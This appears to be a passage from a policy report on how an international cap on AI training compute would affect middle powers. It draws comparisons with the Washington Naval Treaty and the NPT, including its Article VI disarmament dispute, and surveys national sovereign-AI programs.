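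Updating an old model would often be illegal as well. The Swiss made Apertus 1.5 by training the first version on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Featherless AI's *Apertus v1.5 70B*. That took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Yet the draft would let them spend the same compute on a new model if the inspectors approved. The post-training limit would still allow a 70-billion-parameter model to be trained on about 240 billion more tokens. That is a quarter of what the first SEA-LION models used, so a government could probably still adapt an existing open model to its own language.

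Other proposed limits fall in between. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists proposals with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁵ would lock middle powers out of the frontier. Switzerland could train a slightly larger Apertus, but nobody could legally match GPT-4, let alone Grok 4. A cap of 10²⁷ would give middle powers a chance to approach the frontier, because the leaders could only double Grok 4's compute while the Swiss could multiply theirs by 160.

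The level of the cap also determines how many developers it affects. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. A separate Epoch AI list from around the same time has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, of which only three, Metabrain and two from Mistral, came from outside the United States and China. A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would not affect nearly any middle power's program. It would also give the right to keep using the largest models almost entirely to American and Chinese developers.

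### Whether anyone could climb to 10²⁸

Permission to catch up helps a state little if it lacks the chips to do so. To reach 10²⁸ FLOP within ten years, Switzerland would have to slightly more than double the compute used in its largest training run every year. If that compute grew by only 50% a year, it would need 18 years.

Waslekar designed the proposal for India. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) report that the Indian government's AI program had 38,000 chips in late 2025 and urge it to at least double that number by 2028. If all 38,000 were H100s running at the efficiency MIRI assumes, and they worked together on nothing else, they would take more than eight years to perform 10²⁸ operations. Finishing in 100 days would take about 1.2 million H100s, 31 times as many.

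That isn't hopeless. India would have to double its stock about every two years for a decade, and the target in Waslekar and colleagues requires roughly that pace or a little slower. But the chips are also supposed to serve startups and researchers, who rent them at a subsidized 65 rupees an hour. The main obstacle to Waslekar's plan is that India would have to keep buying on this scale from foreign companies for ten years, and those companies or foreign governments could refuse.

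### What an equal limit leaves unequal

A uniform limit on training restricts the models a state can train in the future, but not the ones it already has. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would keep models trained with hundreds of times the compute the agreement would allow. The technical body could test models trained under the agreement, but a party would get access to a model it had not trained only if the owner agreed. This effectively grandfathers existing large models, although the draft does not create a separate class of states with a right to them.

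How much a fixed ranking matters depends on open-weight models. If a halt froze both open and closed models, a state relying on open ones would stay about four months behind the best closed models until the halt ended. For most purposes that is a small disadvantage. It would be larger if the companies that publish weights held back their best models once they knew no better ones were coming.

If a halt came late, existing models might lose their exemption. *The Closing Window* (2026), which takes MIRI's limits as its model of a workable regime, warns that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Inspectors could, for example, check that chips run only approved models. The leaders would then lose part of the advantage that grandfathering gave them, while the smaller states would also depend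 on the leaders to approve the models they run.

Chips may be the more lasting advantage. Owners keep the chips they have, and a country with more chips can run more copies of a permitted model, for more users or on harder problems. MIRI's draft lets members buy chips from each other, with a presumption of approval, so a rich middle power could narrow the gap. That country could not easily start making chips, because any transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the consent of both council members. The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and on better ways to make them, so China, whose factories lag well behind Taiwan's, could be stuck with its present methods.

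Training methods are harder to freeze. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies have invested heavily in finding more efficient ones. Grok 4 used a record amount of data in its first stage of training but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements that other laboratories had. Two states under the same cap could therefore produce quite different models.

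MIRI cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods are two years ahead gets as much from 10²⁴ FLOP as the others would from 9 × 10²⁴. Under the draft, monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft's limits on research would stop the leaders from improving their methods further, but they would also stop those who lack the methods from discovering them independently.

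A cap on compute alone has the opposite weakness. If the same rate continued through the ten years of Waslekar's cap, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP at the end would achieve as much as a run today with about 59,000 times the compute. The cap would limit the size of training runs far more than it limited AI, and the ranking would come to depend on who had the best methods. India would benefit along with everyone else if researchers published those methods, but if the leading companies kept them secret, the gap could widen even while every state obeyed the cap.

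Even a halt that applies only to the leader closes the gap slowly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month gap because four-fifths of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that spread slows as the gap closes. The calibration is illustrative, and the modeled rival is much closer to the frontier than any middle power is. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that stopping the leaders would by itself let other states catch up.

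A license system could fix the ranking more directly, by naming who may work at the frontier. Ansari reports that Haydn Belfield would supplement his chip agreement with a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments for frontier AI. A country that joined only the chip agreement could well take on its obligations without gaining any of the partnership's powers. MIRI's approvals are also licenses of a kind, but China could refuse one to an American company.

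### A fixed ratio: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended that race by limiting the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with lower limits for France and Italy. The naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, but their ranking did not change. Because of those cuts, MIRI cites the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

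Japan's navy wanted 70% of American tonnage and got 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because he believed Japan would do worse in an unlimited race against a much richer country. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio, and in the 1930s they prevailed. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and was free of its limits after 1936.

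The fixed ratio had mixed success in holding the ranking in place. The ratio for battleships lasted about 15 years, but the treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, and the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty limited those too in 1930. Katō was probably right that 60% was better than what Japan would get without a treaty. Japan still left, because his successors compared its share with America's rather than with what it would have had after an unlimited race.

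A ratio for AI chips would put middle powers in a similar position. The United States is gaining share every year, so a ratio based on today's holdings would protect other countries from falling further behind. Their governments would still have to defend a treaty that made their inferior position law. Unlike Japan, which could build its own battleships, most middle powers cannot build their own AI chips, so China is the state that could wreck a chip ratio by leaving.

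The parties would also have to agree on which chips to count and who owns them. The 1922 negotiators could list the battleships by name, but hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Estimates of China's share also differ. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or under 6%, while another of Epoch AI's counts gives 18%. The gap probably reflects what each count includes, but China's quota would be about three times as large under the second.

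### Cut-off dates and the rush to beat them

Grandfathering rewards states for what they finish before the cut-off date. Japan commissioned the battleship Mutsu on October 24, 1921, less than three weeks before the Washington conference opened. The Americans regarded the ship as unfinished and proposed to scrap it along with others under construction, but Japan insisted on keeping it. The resulting compromise raised the limits for all three navies. Japan scrapped an older battleship instead, the United States completed two more modern battleships, and Britain built two new ones.

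MIRI's draft would encourage the same behavior, because it lets developers keep any model that exists when the agreement enters into force, and they would know that date in advance. Under the same MIRI assumptions about efficiency, India's 38,000 chips could in theory perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the last 100 days before that date, which is two-thirds of the estimate for Grok 4 and about 50 times the estimate for Apertus. That is the best case for a last-minute national program. It would give India a model that no latecomer could legally match, provided that India had engineers who could complete such a large run successfully at the first attempt.

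But the leading states would rush too. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s. In the same 100 days, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, 18 times as many as India's chips could. An announced date would probably advance every state but barely change their ranking. It would also cause the burst of large training runs that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

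The usual remedy is to choose a date that has already passed. When Alaska's halibut fishery moved to individual quotas in 1995, managers based each boat's share on its catches between 1984 and 1990, before the regional fishery council approved the plan in 1991. Catching more fish in 1993 or 1994 therefore didn't increase anyone's share. American fishery councils also announce "control dates" early, warning that boats that enter a fishery after that date may get no rights. The NPT's cut-off of January 1, 1967, likewise came 18 months before the treaty opened for signature.

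For AI, a backdated rule might permit only models completed before the talks became public. Companies could comply by shutting down newer closed models. Nobody could recall newer open-weight models, because copies would be all over the world. The rule would therefore work best against the leading American companies, which keep their best models closed. A similar rule could base chip quotas on an old inventory.

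Backdating has a drawback for states that worry about their rank. It prevents a rush by making late efforts worthless, so it also shuts out a country that began building in good faith a year too late. Nor does it remove the incentive to build very early. A government that suspects a future treaty will use 2027 as its baseline has a reason to finish something in 2027, before any treaty is under discussion. That incentive goes away only if the agreement doesn't base anyone's rights on what they had.

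### What the leaders would give up

MIRI acknowledges that its plan has drawbacks, including that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. On this view, a cap hurts the leading states most, so it would erode their lead rather than freeze the ranking.

There are good reasons to think the draft would burden the leading states most. It would ban the training runs that American companies are making now, while most states have never attempted one above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Indiana data center, which cost about $35 billion according to Epoch AI, could only run existing models and do small amounts of training. If inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing, the operators would have to switch them off. A country with few chips would have little to declare and would lose little. The council's members would also pay for the whole system.

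Such a cap would also stop trailing states from falling further behind. A government that doubted it could ever keep pace might reasonably prefer permanent second place to steady decline.

The United States could lose the most from a cap and still stay first, though. An American company that gives up its next five models still has its present ones, and under MIRI's draft no Swiss or Indian developer could legally train models as good. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead.

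MIRI's phrase fits the American lead over China better. China would gain an equal vote and a veto over American training runs, and its models would never again be more than a few months behind. Its shortage of chips would matter less once nobody could do large training runs, although American companies could still run far more copies of their existing models. The draft would make the two states equals, at least in formal power, like the two navies rated 5 in the Washington ratio. Most middle powers would have no vote on the thresholds or the exemptions, and the council could keep denying them one for decades.

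## The NPT's two classes of state and the Article VI dispute

The NPT is the best-documented case of a treaty that put most of the world's states in a lower class. Its five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, but nearly all the other members have stayed in the treaty. Whether that is encouraging for a compute cap depends on why they stayed.

### How the treaty sorts states

Under Article IX(3), a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to meet it.

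The rule also prevents states that tested later from joining as nuclear-weapon states. India tested a device in 1974, but it could join the NPT only by giving up its weapons. The parties could in theory amend the date. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment that would admit another nuclear-weapon state.

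The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear state make them. The other states must renounce the weapons and let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require inspections of the five, and in 1966 this exemption annoyed even close allies of the United States. ACDA (2025), a once-confidential history from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, records that Canada objected to the "discriminatory" features of the American position and wanted mandatory inspections for everyone. Britain was unwilling to let international inspectors into its civilian plants.

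Article VI, on disarmament, binds both classes, though only one of them has nuclear weapons to give up.

### From Mexico's draft to Article VI

The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the treaty between themselves. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where eight nonaligned countries also had seats. Those drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble.

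Several non-nuclear states had wanted much stronger disarmament commitments. India and Sweden proposed what Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, calls a "package deal", in which non-nuclear states would renounce the bomb if the nuclear powers agreed to end nuclear tests, stop producing material for weapons and cut their arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that no treaty was possible on those terms. Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador, agreed, saying that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing a treaty.

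In an April 1967 memo published in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), the State Department's head of policy planning described non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". US allies felt this fear as strongly as nonaligned states did. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the Americans that the treaty should lead to disarmament "rather than just a weapons freeze". The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Both governments were then negotiating with Washington over how American nuclear weapons would protect them.

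In September 1967 Castañeda proposed a separate article on disarmament. The final version, from March 1968, kept the outline of his proposal but was much weaker.

| | Mexico's draft | Final Article VI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must negotiate | "Each nuclear-weapon State Party" | "Each of the Parties" |
| How fast | "with all speed and perseverance" | "at an early date", for the end of the arms race only |
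| Purpose of the talks | "to arrive at further agreements" | "effective measures" |
| Named steps | Ending tests, ending production, liquidating stockpiles, eliminating weapons and their means of delivery | None |

The telegrams that Burr collected show how this happened. The American delegation disliked "all speed" because later conferences might use it to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their word. Adrian Fisher, the chief American negotiator, thought it impossible to agree with the Soviets on any list of measures. His Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, was less worried about the article. He thought the two countries would be negotiating for many years anyway and that admitting it would do no harm. The two delegations also removed the word "nuclear" before "disarmament". Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained in February 1968 that the nuclear powers' duties had become considerably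 weaker, and got "nuclear" and "at an early date" added.

The non-nuclear states also got a review of the treaty every five years. British officials planned to tell West Germany that this would let non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found the results unsatisfactory. Sweden tried and failed to make a lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty. Finally, the treaty would last only 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. Until 1995, the non-nuclear states could therefore make a real threat to refuse a long extension.

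### India's refusal and its 1974 test

India publicly objected that the treaty restricted the states without nuclear weapons but left the others free to build more. In 1966 it tried to circulate a nonaligned draft that included nuclear disarmament, inspections for all states and an end to the production of weapons material. The Americans "nipped" the attempt "in the bud", according to the ACDA history.

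India also had reasons to want a bomb. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. An American document in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes India with "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". Harries writes that India was already moving toward a weapon by the mid-1960s. India's objection to the treaty may have been sincere, but it also protected the option of building a bomb, which the government wanted to keep.

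In 1966 American officials heard rumors that India might explode a nuclear device and call it a peaceful tool for digging canals or mines. Pakistan made the charge in public, India denied it, and the Americans considered it unfounded. Fisher told the Geneva committee that August that nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon, which is why the NPT bans both for non-nuclear states. In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

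India's 1974 nuclear test broke no promise under the NPT, because India had never signed the treaty. Other countries responded by tightening controls on nuclear exports, and India spent decades largely cut off from foreign reactors and fuel. It tested again in 1998. In 2008 the main supplier states exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade without requiring it to disarm. India is therefore the best nuclear precedent for a state that thinks it should build first and seek acceptance afterward. But acceptance took 34 years, and the treaty still does not count India as a nuclear-weapon state.

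### What Article VI requires

The legal dispute turns on whether the nuclear powers promised to disarm or only to negotiate about it.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the more demanding reading of Article VI, under which negotiations must produce a result. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether threatening or using nuclear weapons was ever legal. In its reply the court added that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament".

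Christopher Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) gives the fullest defense of the other reading. Ford, then a US official responsible for nonproliferation, argues that the court's opinion was only advisory and that nobody had asked it about Article VI. He argues that the drafters wrote plain commands elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have written one requiring states to conclude negotiations if they had meant to. On his reading, the preamble expects states to eliminate their arsenals under a treaty on general disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces, and not before such a treaty exists. He also says that the negotiators considered binding disarmament steps and rejected them.

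Ford's reading of the text is the stronger one. Mexico's draft called for talks "to arrive at" agreements, and the two superpowers removed those words. His wider claim that the United States has an excellent record of compliance is weaker. Even on his reading, the five nuclear-weapon states must pursue negotiations in good faith. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that none were under way among them in 2026. A government could answer that others refused to negotiate, but it would need to show that it had tried.

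Britain and the United States also backed the legal promise with a political one. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". William Foster, who led the American delegation, said in 1968 that everyone agreed the treaty should be a step toward further disarmament. Non-nuclear governments could reasonably take such statements as part of what they were agreeing to.

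The nuclear powers renewed their Article VI promise in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years were ending and they needed votes to make it permanent. That April, four of them declared that "the nuclear arms race has ceased", which the Los Alamos Study Group disputes because work on better weapons continued. In May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted principles that called for a complete test ban by 1996 and "systematic and progressive" cuts in nuclear weapons. George Bunn writes in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that the United States won the extension with promises it then failed to keep. States finished a test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate voted it down in 1999, and it is still not in force.

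At the 2000 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the parties listed 13 practical steps toward it. Ford maintains that this created no new legal duty. He writes that the conference could have adopted a binding interpretation of Article VI but did not. In June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although one of the steps had called for strengthening it.

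Making the treaty permanent in 1995 also took away the non-nuclear states' threat not to renew it. Harries describes the 25-year term as a pressure valve that the 1995 decision closed. Their remaining options were weak. BASIC's *Is UK disarmament quite so irrelevant?* reports that the Arab League once threatened to reassess the extension, although nobody knew how it could. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued the nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice in 2014. In 2016 the court dismissed the cases it heard without deciding whether any state had broken Article VI.

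In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every state that joins. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, none of them nuclear-armed. According to Wilton Park, it grew out of dissatisfaction with the pace of disarmament. The states most frustrated by what they saw as a broken promise to disarm had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, and they responded by renouncing them again. Wilton Park also reports that the new treaty's members call the NPT the cornerstone of non-proliferation and regard their treaty as a complement to it.

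### Warheads then and now

The five nuclear-weapon states together have far fewer warheads than when they signed, but their individual stockpiles have moved in opposite directions. The table gives rounded estimates from the Federation of American Scientists and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | 1968 | January 2025 |
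|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,600 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 9,400 | 4,300 |
| Britain | 300 | 225 |
| France | 36 | 290 |
| China | 35 | 600 |
| Total | 39,400 | 9,100 |

The reduction is larger when measured from the Cold War peak, when American and Soviet stocks together reached 60,000 to 80,000 nuclear weapons, according to an estimate cited by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Most of the cuts came from bargains between Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War. It is hard to credit Article VI with much of this, since both countries had strong reasons of their own to disarm, and the arms race sped up for almost two decades after they signed the treaty.

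The trend may now be reversing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 and has not been replaced. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the Arms Control Association statement, China is still expanding its arsenal, France has announced an increase, and the United States has threatened to resume nuclear tests. The statement concludes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting Article VI.

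### Three review conferences without agreement

The 2026 NPT review conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus on his eight-page draft and never put it forward. He told reporters that an important reason was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association's magazine that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

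*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026), an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, traces the deadlock to Iran, a single regional issue, and not to disarmament. The two earlier failures fit that pattern. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

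Others spread the blame more widely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* reports that Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, while several countries were ready to in 2026, and finds splits among the five nuclear powers. In an interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, the head of Russia's delegation, Andrei Belousov, pointed to Israeli and American actions and to political contradictions. Russia's foreign ministry does not consider the lack of a document a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

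Goodman is probably right about what stopped the text in May, but the dispute over Iran also concerned the treaty's two classes of state. A nuclear-weapon state had bombed inspected facilities in a non-nuclear state and then wanted the conference to single out the country it had bombed. Viet mentioned difficulties in more than one section. Disarmament was also an obstacle at the 1980 and 1990 conferences, which ended without a final declaration largely because states disagreed over a test ban.

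### Did the broken promise lead states to build?

If resentment of the two classes led states to build nuclear weapons, the governments that disliked the treaty in 1968 should be the ones that built them. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) records that the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA roll call shows that Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. India, Brazil, Argentina and France were among those that abstained.

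Of these 25 states, all but India later joined the treaty, France as a nuclear-weapon state. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa voted in favor but acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, so a government's vote in 1968 was a poor guide to what it would build. North Korea was not yet a UN member and did not vote.

The breach of Article VI also cannot have started the Indian and Israeli efforts, because both countries were working toward weapons before the article existed. Pakistan committed itself to a bomb after losing a war to India in 1971. South Africa built six bombs while it was isolated and fighting in Angola, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea joined, cheated and left, citing American threats. Several of these governments complained about unfair treatment, but each was arming against a particular enemy.

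Sweden, by contrast, had done serious research on a bomb of its own and pressed as hard as anyone in Geneva for disarmament, but it signed in 1968 anyway and ended the work. Brazil and Argentina denounced the treaty as discriminatory for decades, kept sensitive nuclear programs outside it, and joined in the 1990s after settling their rivalry. When Brazil joined in 1998, the treaty was already permanent and the nuclear powers still had tens of thousands of warheads.

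Harries explains this by noting that it is unjust to let some states keep a weapon and forbid it to others, but that for most countries, most of the time, this injustice is a much smaller threat than neighbors with the bomb. He also warns that a demand for disarmament can give political cover to governments that want to weaken the treaty for other reasons.

The broken promise still weakened the treaty, because states that feel cheated resist new obligations. Brazil, for instance, said in its 2008 defense strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it has not agreed to the IAEA's stronger inspection rules. A treaty can become unable to adapt well before its members leave. This resistance might damage a compute cap more than it has damaged the NPT, because the cap's thresholds would need regular revision as algorithms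 improve.

### Studies of the treaty's effect

Few states have built nuclear weapons since 1970, but the treaty may not be the reason. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Ford presumes that North Korea built its first weapon while it was still a party, so it may be an exception.

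This evidence is limited because states choose whether to join the treaty. A government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing, and one that does can stay outside, so members would build fewer weapons than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. India, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside the treaty while they built their weapons, which would be expected whether or not the treaty works.

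Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this selection. They used states' records of joining other international agreements to estimate each state's willingness to accept such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Ratifying the NPT was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's summary, they propose that inspections and reporting reduce governments' uncertainty about each other and give them more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics gives leaders further reasons to comply.

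The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it. A government might sign many treaties on trade and human rights and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbor. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 quantitative studies reached different results, and examines whether statistics can settle the question. Statistics may not be able to, because nearly every state now belongs to the NPT, which leaves few outsiders for comparison, and few states have ever tried to build a bomb.

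Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop proliferation after learning from early cases that it disrupted their own alliances. The superpowers could feasibly coerce some states only if most of the others complied voluntarily, and the treaty's bargain secured that compliance. The theory predicts that the superpowers would respond to states that failed to join or comply. Coe and Vaynman found support for this in the treaty's negotiation and in a data set of superpower reactions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

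Their account fits how Washington treated its own allies. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to give up a weapons program, and American pressure also stopped Taiwan's program. Membership made coercion easier to justify. CSSS/JMCNS's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019) notes that when a state disregarded its binding promise, others had a solid basis for acting against it.

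Together, the studies make it more likely than not that the treaty slowed the spread of the bomb, but they suggest that Article VI played only a supporting role. Burr's documents show that Washington and Moscow accepted the article mainly to win signatures, and it did help win them. Once states had joined, security and superpower pressure seem to have kept them in the treaty.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

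A compute cap negotiated by the United States and China would repeat much of the NPT's history. The two leading states would settle a draft between themselves, and other states would fear being made permanently second-class. The nuclear record suggests that most governments would complain and seek changes, but would sign if the agreement protected them from something worse. It is less clear whether a compute cap would give them that protection.

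Sweden was safer if Finland had no nuclear weapons, but it is hard to see how it would be safer if Finland had no large language model. States without frontier AI would gain from limits on it mainly if the technology threatens everyone, as many supporters of a halt believe. In that case the leading states' own models are the main danger, so an agreement that exempted those states would offer the others little.

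States would also give up more under a compute cap than under the NPT. A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still generate nuclear power, because the treaty lets it run reactors and ordinary reactor fuel is not suitable for a bomb. Harmful and beneficial uses of AI cannot be separated this way, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a bank that wants to fix them. Hatz's review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history lists AI's wide civilian use among the most common objections to the comparison, along with the role of private companies and disagreement about the risks. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

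Deterrence helped make nuclear inequality tolerable. France, with 290 warheads, can deter Russia, with more than 4,000, because a few dozen would do unbearable damage. A state with none can rely on an ally's, as Japan and Germany do. The position of a state without warheads also didn't steadily worsen after it signed the NPT, because the bomb gave its owners little more in 1990 than it had in 1970. There is no known level at which more AI capability stops mattering, so a gap between states could keep growing if the leaders were free to advance. Hatz reviews one group of scholars who think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping others. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

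States would also be harder to classify under an AI treaty than under the NPT. A nuclear test registers on seismic instruments in other countries, so nobody disputed which five states had exploded a device by the end of 1966. Training a model produces no such signal, and outsiders estimate the compute behind leading models, sometimes very roughly. A state that wanted to qualify could exaggerate its compute, and one that feared inspection could understate it. A cutoff date in an AI treaty would therefore have to rest on developers' records.

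A ban on transfers would also work differently for AI. Article I of the NPT forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone, but no non-nuclear state lost a weapon it was already using when the treaty took effect. The AI equivalent would forbid companies to publish the weights of their strongest models, and states without such models of their own would then lose the open models on which many national programs depend.

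Disarmament is the hardest part of the NPT to apply to AI. Technicians can take a warhead apart and dilute its uranium into reactor fuel, and inspectors can watch some of this, whereas a trained model is a file. Switzerland's Apertus, with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. A company could delete its model in front of inspectors and keep a copy they would never find.

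The effect of honest deletion might not last either. Suppose xAI destroyed every copy of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed to a third each year. After six years anyone could train an equal model with 1/729 of the compute, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. Deleting models would therefore achieve little unless the agreement also restricted research.

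Chips are closer to warheads because inspectors can count them, switch them off or destroy them, and a hidden copy of a model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. A disarmament clause for AI would probably have to cover the leaders' data centers, which also serve hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses their models. If researchers found a way to make powerful models safe, the agreement could also end the inequality by letting the other states catch up, an option the NPT never offered.

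## What governments say and do about restrictions on AI

If governments fund national AI models because they fear a compute cap, some trace of that fear should appear in their published reasons for funding AI or in how they responded to actual and proposed limits. There have been three such limits since the start of 2025. The United States set chip quotas by country in January 2025 and cut foreign users off from two leading models in June 2026. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

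### The aims in official documents

CSET sorts the motives for sovereign AI into three groups. National interest covers security and economic growth. Technological sovereignty means controlling sensitive data and infrastructure and relying less on foreign suppliers. Soft power is influence through culture, values and technical standards. CSET applies these categories to India, France and Singapore, among others. CSET does not cover South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, but the categories also fit their programs and are used for them in the last two rows of the table.

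| State | Program or strategy | Main stated aims | Motives in CSET's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | IndiaAI Mission (2024) | Shared computing power, Indian models, "tech sovereignty" | All three |
| France | National AI strategy (since 2018) | French and European suppliers, less dependence on the United States and China | Technological sovereignty |
| Singapore | National AI Strategy (second version, 2023) | Links to foreign partners, models for the region's languages | Soft power |
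| South Korea | Independent foundation model project (2025) | Korean models close to the best foreign ones | National interest, technological sovereignty |
| United Arab Emirates | National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 (2019) | World leadership in AI by 2031, investment, talent | National interest, soft power |

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion). The money goes to shared chips, data sets, startups and training. The government promised that the mission would secure the country's technological sovereignty.

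In November 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron asked the European Union to apply "sovereignty criteria" when it selects its AI gigafactories (very large computing centers) and to prefer European suppliers in public purchasing. He complained that China buys only Chinese products and the United States prefers American ones, while Europe in practice prefers products from elsewhere.

Singapore's strategy, by contrast, favors linking to networks abroad and sharing resources with like-minded partners, which CSET takes as a sign that the government considers interdependence a strength.

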